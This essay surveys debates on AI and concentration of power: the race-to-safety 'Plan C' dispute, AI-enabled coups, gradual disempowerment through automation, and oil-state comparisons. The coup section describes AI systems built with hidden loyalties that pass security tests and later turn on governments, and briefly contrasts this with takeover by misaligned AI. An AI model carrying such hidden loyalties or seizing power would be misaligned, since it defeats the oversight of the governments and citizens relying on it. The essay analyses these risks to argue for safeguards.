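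Alexander's case depends on how likely a general pause is. In the reconstruction by Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a global pause, or "Plan A", would be best but will probably not happen. Many of the futures that go well therefore have no pause, and Alexander groups futures without one as "Plan C". If the people who worry most about alignment leave, they make those futures worse, because the companies that worry least will then lead. Mowshowitz calls the claim about Plan C Alexander's strongest point, but expects reasonable forms of quitting and speaking out to help even there.

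Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered in late November with *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). As he describes Plan C, careful companies widen their lead, then agree among themselves to pause when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They put all their effort into making one system safe and release it just before the careless companies catch up.

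A developer that plans to use its lead over rivals to pause for safety work needs a lead longer than that work takes. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic is following such a plan and will probably have a lead of less than a month. If the remaining safety work took a year, the company would have to release the system with most of that work undone or let a rival go first. CA23 allows that the strategy might be the best one if the risk of misalignment is negligible, but in that case the pause would hardly matter.

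Buterin's main objection is moral and comes from Alexander's own earlier writing. Alexander once called honest debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for everyone. Racing is more like violence, because chips, money and secrecy help a careless company as much as a careful one. Buterin also applies a version of the golden rule, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If several companies race because each believes it is the most careful, at most one of them is right. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his argument that several laboratories following Plan C could each see the others as dangerous, producing an arms race.

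*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says that this misses his order of preference. He wants a mutual pause that includes governments, and failing that, a pause among the careful companies. If bargaining fails, he denies that the better side should surrender. He writes that nobody asks good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, and that no country should give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

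In one of Pace's analogies, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. If the government then stops the cartels itself, should it reward the armed citizens or arrest them too? Pace's example assumes an authority that can stop both groups. Alexander's examples assume there is no such authority, which is closer to the present situation. But a company that rushes to build superintelligence might kill everyone on Earth, a risk that Ukraine's army doesn't create by fighting well.

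AI companies also have options besides racing or surrendering. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop its research on new capabilities and move the staff to alignment and products. If nobody followed, the company would start training again, having lost only some of its lead. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working, and companies do not usually act on such evidence.

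Even if the careful company wins and makes its system safe, it would for a while be too powerful for anyone to force it to share. Plan C's defenders therefore need a reason to expect the company to give up that power. Its good safety record is only weak evidence, because withholding a dangerous model would have been the responsible choice and doesn't show that the company would share a safe one.

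### Abuse, error and domination

The most familiar argument against concentrated power is that people abuse it. A ruler who cannot lose office can take what he likes and punish anyone who complains. Choosing a good ruler helps only until he changes, dies or falls under the influence of someone worse. If the chance of any of these is 1% a year, it is about 39% over fifty years.

A good ruler can also be wrong. The king of Portugal refused to pay for Columbus's voyage, so Columbus went to Spain instead. A single ruler of Europe could have stopped the voyage with one refusal. With many rulers, one may try what the others reject, and everyone can compare the results. Those results may still be bad. The Portuguese experts were right that Columbus had badly underestimated the distance to Asia, and his arrival was a catastrophe for the people of the Caribbean. But spreading power gives a better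 chance of discovering a mistake and stopping it before everyone has made it.

AI companies make a technical version of this argument. Willison (2026) quotes an open letter from July 2026, eventually signed by 235 companies including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which warns that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". Many of the signatories make money when more people run AI, so their agreement is weak evidence. But the engineering point still holds, because if every hospital, bank and ministry uses the same model, one hidden flaw can affect all of them on the same day.

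The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that even if the ruler is never cruel and never wrong, people would still lack freedom. He thinks a slave whose master is so kind that he never gives an order is plainly still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he wished. The slave therefore lives under domination, even though he would count as free on the usual view of freedom as the absence of interference.

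If the head of an AI company controlled every superintelligent system and governed the world through them for fifty years, Pettit's account implies that her subjects would be unfree the whole time, even if she kept the courts open, let newspapers insult her, and never harmed anyone. They would have each of their rights only because she had chosen not to take it away. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, doesn't use Pettit's vocabulary but reaches much the same conclusion, that once superintelligence exists, people would keep their civil liberties only if those who controlled the systems allowed it.

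Depending on a good ruler's goodwill can still harm people's welfare. Her subjects have a reason to flatter her and keep quiet about her mistakes, which makes it harder for her to notice them. She may also change. If she were certain to stay good and nobody felt any fear, those harms would disappear, and the rest of Pettit's objection would concern her subjects' standing. Someone who believes in equal citizenship could think that decisive, though a hedonist could reasonably give it no weight.

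Another difficulty is that any government strong enough to protect people can also interfere with them. Pettit answers that power is not domination when the people subject to it share control over it. A police officer who needs a warrant, answers to a court and can lose her job has power over a suspect, but she can't use it at will. Critics reply that enough citizens acting together could always ignore the court. That seems true, and it suggests that domination is a matter of degree. Someone who would have to persuade forty million people before abusing you has much less power over you than someone who could act alone.

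### Ruling without soldiers or officials

So far, even the worst rulers have had to persuade somebody. In August 1991, hardliners attempting a coup in Moscow had tanks in the streets, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. Governments also need clerks to keep records and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse, leak or strike.

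Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems better than top human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking would remove a check on coups, even in established democracies: the need for soldiers and officials to cooperate. A head of state could replace them with machines that obey only him. Militaries would be cautious about such systems, but fear of falling behind another country could make them hurry. After the coup, strikes would achieve little, because machines could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler would not have to keep the people who had helped him happy, because he could replace them too.

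AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company might tell the systems doing its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would help design later ones. The army and the ministries would deploy these systems after they passed security tests, and the systems would turn against the government when he chose. Since an entire workforce can be copies of a few systems, one act of tampering could affect a very large number of them.

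A small group with sole access to the strongest AI systems might need neither trick. Davidson and colleagues expect that it could use superhuman planning, persuasion and cyber attacks to gain power step by step until a coup was possible.

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a shorter post by the same three people, compares this danger with a takeover by AI itself. In an AI takeover, a misaligned superhuman system seizes power for itself, while in an AI-enabled coup it seizes power for the few people who control it. Better alignment removes only the danger of an AI takeover. The post adds that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI.

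Automated loyalty may be harder to get than this suggests. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes an old problem for autocrats. Capable subordinates are the most able to overthrow them, so they tend to appoint loyal but incompetent ones and govern badly as a result. AI appears to offer a way out, because a program can detect changes in a local official's spending or meetings without relying on informants who have their own interests, and another program could replace the official altogether. Gunitsky's title suggests he doubts that dictators will succeed. One reason for doubt is that a dictator who automates his army must trust whoever built it not to have given it secret loyalties, which threaten him as much as they threaten a parliament.

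That is only a little comfort, because the engineers could stage a coup themselves. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies write and enforce rules against misuse, check their models for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several outside parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. If three unrelated companies supply the software for an army's vehicles, someone planning a coup has to corrupt all three or defeat the vehicles still under legitimate control. This restores some of the protection that disobedient soldiers used to give, as long as the suppliers are separate and do not all build on the same model.

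### How likely is control by a few?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter, gives the most specific recent estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves alignment.

More than half of that risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. In the most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%. The author puts this figure so low mainly because a company's home government can see the company gaining power and step in.

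The numbers are one person's judgement. They combine direct guesses about each route with a simple model whose inputs are guesses about smaller questions. Breaking a problem up this way can reveal a forgotten step, but it doesn't turn the guesses into data. If a route needed five independent steps, its overall chance would be 12% if each step had a 65% chance, 24% if each had 75%, and 44% if each had 85%. Few people could say with confidence which of those three chances per step was right for a political event that has never happened. The author describes the ranges as wide.

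The 23% is also easy to misquote, because it applies only if both assumptions hold. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of that should put the chance of this outcome at 11 or 12%, and count takeover by misaligned AI separately.

The ranking of the routes may be more useful than the total. If heads of government are the larger danger, moving frontier AI from private companies into a national project could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. However, the low figure for companies depends on governments noticing what companies do. A secret loyalty is designed to go unnoticed, and Davidson and colleagues think company leaders are most likely to introduce one. Anyone who finds that scenario plausible should probably put the company routes higher than 8%.

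### Ten controllers instead of one

Spreading power out makes it more likely that at least one controller has good values, but it doesn't necessarily make a good future much more likely. Suppose that each possible controller independently has a 30% chance of having good values. The chance that at least one is good rises from 30% with one controller to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, with ten.

But if the ten divide the world's resources equally, the expected share in good hands is still 30%, because each tenth has a 30% chance of being in good hands. Spreading control makes the share less variable without raising its average. Whether that helps depends on how the value of the future changes with the good controllers' share. The table compares several possibilities, scoring a future as 1 if good controllers hold everything and 0 if they hold nothing.

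| How the good controllers' share matters | One controller | Ten controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Value is proportional to the share | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Diminishing returns (value is the square root of the share) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Increasing returns (value is the square of the share) | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| At least six good controllers are needed, and then all goes well | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| One good controller is enough for all to go well | 0.30 | 0.97 |

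Diminishing returns are the simplest reason to spread control. If a tenth of the resources is enough to keep the world's art, species and religions alive, then having the first tenth in good hands matters far more than having the last. Increasing returns favor concentrating control, for example if the best future needs a single project that uses nearly everything. The fourth row shows that when most candidates are bad, letting ten of them decide everything by majority vote is much worse than letting one chosen at random decide.

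A second reason to spread out control is that controllers can trade. If three good controllers out of ten care mainly about what happens in distant galaxies, and the other seven care mainly about status on Earth, a trade might give both groups most of what they want. This works only if the controllers want different things and keep their bargains. But they can also make threats. Dickens warns that many superintelligent agents with different goals could fight wars, or threaten torture to get their way and sometimes carry out the threat.

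The third consideration is correction, since bad controllers may learn from good ones. If each bad controller has a 20% chance of doing so whenever there is at least one good controller, the expected share of good controllers rises from 30% to about 43%. A sole bad controller has nobody to learn from. But good controllers may also be persuaded to follow bad ones, and a bad controller who gets rich quickly may attract more imitators than a good one who does not.

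So the 97% figure alone can't support the case for spreading control, which has to rest on diminishing returns, trade or correction. The figure also depends on the controllers being independent, and ten executives from the same industry, advised by the same models, are more like two or three independent controllers than ten. By the same arithmetic, spreading control increases the risk wherever one bad controller can ruin everything. If each has a 5% chance of being willing and able to destroy the world, the risk is 5% with one controller and about 40% with ten.

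### Sharing control without arming everyone

One middle course is for several states to control the most powerful AI jointly, an option that Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) discusses. Much would depend on the voting rule. If any use of the system needs seven votes from ten states, and each state independently has a 20% chance of supporting some abuse of power, the abuse passes less than once in a thousand times, compared with one time in five if a single state decides. The seven-vote rule also makes good decisions harder to pass. If each state has a 60% chance of supporting a badly needed correction, the correction passes only 38% of the time.

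Physical possession of the chips also matters more than votes. If all the chips are in one country, its government could seize them and ignore the other nine. Real joint control would need chips in several countries, or a technical lock that no single member could open. Members would also need to agree early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that agreements to share power are feasible only if work on them starts before AI progress becomes explosive. That makes sense, because a country that doesn't yet know whether it will win has a reason to want protection for the losers.

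Dickens considers going further and gradually giving every person an AI of their own. Everyone would first get an assistant that is clever but not superintelligent. Developers would then make a new generation that is only slightly better, so that it could not defeat all the older systems combined, and give it to everyone too. A developer that kept the new generation to itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win.

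The plan fails unless hardware is spread out as well as software, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a developer's strength is the number of chips it has multiplied by the quality of the AI running on them. A developer with 20% of the world's chips could not beat everyone else combined unless its new AI were more than four times as good as theirs. A developer with half the chips could do so with any improvement at all.

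Dickens gives the gradual approach a 1 to 10% chance of solving the problem of developers who refuse to share, and doubts that it would help if attack turned out to be easier than defence. The approach would also need a binding international agreement to keep progress slow, with monitoring of chips and some way to shut down violators. A world able to enforce such an agreement could instead stop AI progress altogether, which Dickens would prefer. He also points out that personal AI assistants would protect only those who have one. Factory-farmed chickens would not have a superintelligent assistant, and digital minds might not either.

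Freely available model weights already spread out control over AI. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, calls them the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and suggests they could determine whether people live as free yeomen or "corporate serfs". The essay also accepts that once the weights are available, nobody can keep the model from criminals. Buterin thinks the benefits can outweigh this risk. EconoTimes reports that he wants open models combined with widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

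Much of what people want from widely shared AI is not dangerous. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own past statements. It would be good if ten million people did this. But if that many people could design a deadly virus, the world would again be vulnerable to catastrophic misuse by a few of them. A sensible policy would therefore make fact-checking tools widely available and restrict the ability to design viruses. Several independent bodies would have to agree on each restriction, so that safety does not become a pretext for monopoly.

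A model that helps a doctor understand an infection may also help someone else spread it, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Restrictions could instead apply at a later stage than the model's release, for example to laboratories that make DNA to order, since a design is harmless until somebody builds it. That would protect against viruses better than against cyber attacks, which need no laboratory. The more a danger depends on software alone, the harder it is to control how people use a widely released model.

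## What automation does to people's power over institutions

People could lose their power over governments and companies even if nobody set out to take it and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen as machines replace people in one role after another, each time for a sensible reason.

Kulveit and colleagues start with why institutions serve people at all, however imperfectly. Some of the pressure is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The rest comes from institutions' need for people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, a company needs workers and customers, and a religion or a song needs people to pass it on. They suspect that this need matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because it has existed in every society so far.

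AI that can do most mental work removes much of institutions' need for people, and competition then penalises those that keep people on. A company that wants a human to approve every purchase loses business to one that doesn't. A country with human planners may fear a rival whose machines plan faster. Human involvement can begin to decline before the machines are ready. A student who expects AI to read X-rays by the time she qualifies has little reason to train as a radiologist, so good radiologists become scarcer and the case for using AI gets stronger.

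Losses of power in the economy, the state and culture make one another worse. According to the paper, household spending is about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. If wages disappear, so does the spending, unless some other income replaces them. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby against limits on it and to persuade the public that limits are foolish. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, they can still buy food, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs them.

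The least familiar part of the argument concerns culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and customs as things that compete to spread among people. A belief that ruined the community holding it usually died out with that community, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be. If machines write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, such a belief could survive even after ruining the people who hold it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the whole spiral starts with culture, because people get from it the values they use to govern everything else. People whose values had changed in this way might not notice that they had lost anything.

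Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps much richer than today, but have less and less say in what the economy and the state do. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he expects a long pleasant period first. He thought the frightening part would come after the machine economy had doubled so many times that something basic ran short.

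### A state that no longer lives on wages

Taxes are the clearest example of the argument. Rich countries raise more revenue from labour income than from any other source, and Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that this source may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to profits. It taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI then triples the country's output but halves its total wages, and the tax rates stay the same.

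| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 270 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 54 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |
| Extra tax from schooling that raises wages by 5% | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Extra tax from power lines that raise profits by 5% | 0.4 | 2.7 |

If the schooling and the power lines each cost 0.6 a year, only the schooling pays for itself before automation. Afterwards, the schooling loses money and the power lines bring in more than four times their cost. Budgets can therefore shift away from children even if no finance minister dislikes them.

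Automation also weakens citizens' bargaining power. A government that relies on wage taxes needs millions of people to more or less comply, and they can hide income, work less or leave the country. If it relies instead on taxing the profits of a dozen AI companies, it needs the cooperation of their boards, so it has to listen to them. Citizens who live on state payments risk their income when they protest. If machines also do the policing, the government no longer has to worry that officers will refuse to act against their neighbours.

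In this example the state has lost a motive to fund the schools, but it could easily pay for them, since its revenue has risen from 26 to 63. Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work and fight in no wars, because pensioners vote and because most people want their parents looked after. This is good evidence that people can keep political influence after they stop being economically useful. It is weaker evidence about a country where nearly everyone is in the pensioners' position, since today's workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to draw them.

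The chain also depends on wages falling, which is its first step. Long (2026) rejects that premise in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* and advises governments not to change the tax base on the assumption that labour income will decline.

### How far the comparison with oil states goes

*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) compares a future in which powerful organisations earn their money from AI with "rentier states", countries that have lived for decades on money their citizens did not earn. Countries rich in oil or minerals have often grown more slowly and stayed poorer than countries with mixed economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Governments that live on resource income have less incentive to invest in their people. Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for the same loss of incentive in organisations that earn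 their money from AI and gain nothing by investing in people.

Data centres resemble oil fields in some important ways. Both need enormous capital and few workers, and both can let a government collect most of its money from a handful of companies. A ruler with that kind of income can neglect schools without running out of money.

However, rulers with similar oil income have behaved very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers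 provide public services to placate people when there is a credible threat of revolt, but keep the money when they feel safe.

Some people who use the analogy overlook this. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is hard to believe given the mortality figures.

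Norway is the best-known exception. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil, and its national fund holds over $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This should somewhat reassure people in established democracies. It does not settle the matter, because Norwegians still work, most of their government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and no democracy has yet been able to do without nearly everyone's labour.

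In other respects AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other industries, and every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. Drago and Laine think AI would remove both limits on rulers. They also doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with automated surveillance and drones, and note that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later.

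But AI could also be better for ordinary people than oil is. It can make medicine, teaching and legal help cheaper, which oil doesn't do. An AI economy might also be many times richer than any oil state, so its rulers could give everyone a comfortable life for a tiny part of their income. Drago and Laine's case is strongest on incentives and weaker on how much those incentives would matter if rulers could provide for everyone so easily.

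The comparison depends on the claim that being useful protects people. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." The historical evidence for this is limited. Slave owners needed their slaves, and North Korea's government needs its farmers, but neither group gained much power from being needed. Work gives people power only when they can withhold it, which requires unions, the freedom to leave, or employers who compete for them. So automation threatens the influence of Danish nurses far more than that of North Korean farmers, who have very little influence to lose.

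### Would owning the machines be enough?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, made the best-known reply to the economic argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that if machines do all the work and receive no wages, all income goes to the machines' owners, who are people. The owners could have AI advisers invest for them, so it would not matter that they are slower than the machines. If some AI systems did earn wages, competition between their many copies would push those wages down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Davidson accepts that a small group of owners would end up with enormous wealth, which would concentrate power rather than take control away from everyone.

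Kulveit answered that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. He also thinks it would be hard to hold a share of everything during a technological upheaval, when most new wealth may come from companies that did not exist before. Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Income can also belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say over what it collects or how the government spends it.

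The royal example supports Kulveit's argument less than it first appears to. Another participant in the discussion objected that English kings lost power through open conflict rather than a slow, unnoticed drift. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. If humans lost ownership of the machine economy in a similar way, it would look more like a violent takeover than gradual disempowerment.

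A lot depends on whether any wealth escapes human control. Suppose people control 90% of all capital, spend part of the return, and see their holdings grow by 20% a year. The other 10% belongs to AI-run businesses that no person really directs, and these reinvest everything and grow by 30% a year. After about 27 years people control only half of all capital. Their disempowerment is purely relative, because they are more than a hundred times richer than when they started. But if the uncontrolled share begins at zero and the law keeps it there, the process can't start. Davidson sees no competitive reason for it to start, because an owner can let an AI system make money without supervision and still own the proceeds.

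One possible answer from Kulveit and colleagues is that an owner who can't understand what a business is doing may control it only on paper. When Wiblin pressed him on ownership, Duvenaud conceded that he had no "slam-dunk" story in which people eventually lose even a small rent, but he thinks they would be in a very vulnerable position.

For most people the more urgent problem is that they own very little. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares proposals for sharing income as AI goes from being a tool to doing every essential task, and considers it highly plausible that workers will become poorer relative to the owners of capital. Davidson suggests that the state could use taxes on AI to buy investments for everyone and let them spend only the yearly return. A fund as large per person as Norway's, at a 4% return, would pay each person about $12,000 a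 year without parliament having to vote again.

Such a scheme would be far better than a yearly grant that each new government could cut. But it would still rest on a law, and a thief or a hostile parliament could do more harm than today, when people who lose their savings can usually go back to work. Someone would also have to decide how large the payments should be. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that taxing self-sustaining AI systems is like harvesting a fishery, where taking more this year leaves a smaller stock for later, so the right tax rate depends on how much people care about the future.

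### Votes, law and resistance

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study, argues against the idea of gradual disempowerment on the grounds that people, even those who own nothing, will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. The gains from automation will have to go somewhere, it argues, so governments can redirect them.

Duvenaud expects elections to continue but matter less. A party might win by promising to keep humans in charge of hospitals and the army, then find that doing so would make the country fall behind others. Angry voters would elect another party, which would face the same constraint. He also expects politics to become harsher. If everybody lives on shares of a fixed public budget, each group gains by arguing that another deserves less. This is rarely a problem when people earn their own incomes, because one person's success seldom harms her neighbour. Without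 jobs, many people would become full-time activists, and governments might restrict protest in order to function.

Wiblin noticed some tension in this account, in which people lose power because they become unusually good at making trouble. Duvenaud accepts that description. But a population with endless free time and capable AI assistants might also win.

Whether governments would give way depends partly on the threat of revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) presents a formal model of why capitalism survives its crises. In the model, an elite decides how much to share, and everyone else can accept the offer or revolt. The elite offers just enough to make revolt not worthwhile. Suppose a successful revolt would win people 60% of national income, and revolting costs them the equivalent of 10% whether or not it succeeds. With an even chance of success, a revolt is worth 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20%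 to them, so the elite offers 20%. If automated policing with surveillance and drones reduces the chance to one in five, the offer falls to 0.2 × 60 − 10 = 2%.

The same model gives a reason for hope. Because a threat of revolt is temporary, people can't trust promises made while it lasts, so they demand something durable, such as the vote or a constitutional right. *Crisis without Collapse* cites evidence that European countries extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 when the threat of revolution was high. These rights were meant to outlast the pressure that produced them, and many have done so for a century. Still, in the model they last only as long as people keep defending them politically. If that is right, the best time to secure rights to an income and a say in decisions is while strikes can still cause serious disruption.

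Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would lose power smoothly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that every feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people also respond to what they expect, just as a rumour about a bank can cause a run on it. Many would therefore organise against AI long before it made them irrelevant, and the course of events might branch, reverse or break. This is a serious criticism of the scenario as a forecast. It is less damaging to the underlying worry, because people could lose such a conflict, and Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why resistance might fail.

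*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the theory is too optimistic about its starting point, because it needs institutions to be responsive enough today for people to correct them. If they are not, proposals that rely on regulators or parliaments may fail for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) describes how the remaining ability to correct institutions could decline by 2049. Officials are slower than machines, so they delegate more, lose their skills through lack of practice, and eventually cannot resist even if they want to. The scenario is plausible, but Sahoo offers no measurements to support it.

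Even if ordinary citizens lose power, the people at the top might not. Davidson can't see how a few dozen heads of government and company bosses would lose control of obedient AI, since they could ask it whether they were about to. He thinks a future in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit replied that the person nominally in charge of a large state or corporation often serves it more than they control it. Another defender of the paper imagined leaders accepting a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases.

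Davidson seems to have the stronger argument here, because small groups with a lot to lose can often coordinate. But citizens who have lost their influence over the state gain little if a few dozen other people still control it.

### Could AI advocates protect people?

Perhaps everyone could have an AI that understands politics and finance better than any lawyer and works only for that person. Davidson relies heavily on this idea. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar "AI delegates" to speak for people in negotiations that move too fast for humans. Duvenaud calls such help the biggest reason for hope.

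He sees two obstacles. The first is that good advice doesn't remove the need to coordinate. In 1914 many people could see a war coming, and their efforts to protect themselves helped cause it. Makers of online videos know that viewers regret watching clickbait, but anyone who stops making it loses the audience to someone else, so even a perfectly loyal assistant would tell each of them to keep making it. The second is that governments may not allow such assistants. A state that bans AI from helping terrorists will be tempted to ban it from organising an effective protest too, so officials might have the full version and everyone else a restricted one.

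An AI advocate also can't create leverage its client lacks. Even the best negotiator cannot get a raise for someone whose job the employer no longer needs done. The advocate could still help its client find allies, spot a harmful clause in a bill or vote for the candidate who would serve her interests. This help is valuable while votes count, so AI advocates are better at preserving influence than at winning it back.

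People might also stop judging the advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how an AI that only gives advice can erode the control of the person it advises. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in people's real conversations with AI, suggests that this loss of control could spread through competition. Before AI works alone, people who work with it will compete against people who don't. If those who use AI win because they are faster, but their work reflects their values less faithfully, important work will drift away from human values even though people are still credited with it.

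Kulveit points out that if the AI in government serves the American state as an institution, no particular human may direct it, and if it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people. It might, but officials and judges have always disagreed about what that purpose requires, and today voters can replace some of them.

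### Is losing influence bad in itself?

A more basic objection, from Davidson, is that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to let aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake if it would decide better. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* accepts that some versions of disempowerment would look like a utopia, with happy people in a society that benevolent machines run expertly. Even if people should deliberately choose such an arrangement, it doesn't follow that they should drift into it.

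A hedonist would not object to people losing influence if everyone stayed happy, but someone who follows Pettit would call it domination however happy they were. The difference between comfort and control also matters when measuring power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* rejects one common mathematical definition of power because it confuses control with luck. By that definition, a person who receives a fortune whatever she does is very powerful, even though she controls nothing. A generous basic income would be luck of this kind if the government paying it ignored what its citizens wanted.

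Even a hedonist has a practical reason to care about people's influence, since people use it to get mistakes corrected. Duvenaud similarly argues that if people stay in control, they can still choose whatever turns out to be best in the far future, including something very different from human life. The argument assumes that people would choose well. Those who think most humans would waste the opportunity, or that AI systems' own interests deserve great weight, have less reason to agree.

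Losing influence matters much more if the loss is permanent. A patient under anaesthetic has no influence over the surgeon, but people accept this because she will wake up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts permanent disempowerment only where people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. It adds that dependence need not lead there, and that deciding which kinds of influence matter is itself a value judgement.

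### What would show that it is happening

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy (separately from labour's and capital's), the proportion of big corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and how hard new laws are for people to understand. Few of these figures exist yet. Drago and Laine suggest watching government revenue. If the curse took hold, they would expect taxes on companies to rise towards the 30 to 75% of revenue that some resource-rich states get from oil or mining. In 2022 the average was still 11.5% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But Norway, which they cite as a success, would fail this test, so the measure shows how exposed a country is, not whether anyone has been harmed.

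The most cited figure is workers' share of income, which in the United States fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Fortune (2026) gives an average of 55.6% for this decade up to late 2025. Most of the fall therefore came before AI could do much office work, and Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, presents the record low as predating the AI boom. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) says workers' bargaining position has worsened since improving briefly during the pandemic. Part of the fall may come from a change in how income is reported, since *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* explains that changes in tax law led some business owners to report as profit what they would once have reported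 as pay.

The wage share recently fell by nearly a percentage point in one quarter, which is consistent with the theory but also with several others. A falling wage share is also weak evidence about political influence, since people could keep their influence under generous redistribution or lose it while wages were still high.

More direct signs are scattered. The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, which one of the paper's co-authors began in 2025, reports that Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister, hoping to make public purchasing less corrupt. It also reports that OpenAI and the investment firm a16z were putting $100 million into lobbying, and that economists had found falling employment among young people in jobs where AI tends to replace workers. The economists did not claim to have proved that AI was the cause. Rich industries have long lobbied governments,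 and Albania can still dismiss Diella. In Norway, a bestselling book blames oil wealth for high sick leave and falling test scores, but critics dispute this.

A stronger test would compare similar countries or regions as their governments come to depend less on wages. The theory would gain a lot of support if the places where this happened fastest also cut schooling, restricted protest or ignored election results more than the others. It would lose some support if those places expanded public services and voters could still reverse an unpopular use of AI. Nobody has yet published such a comparison, and countries may not vary enough to allow one.

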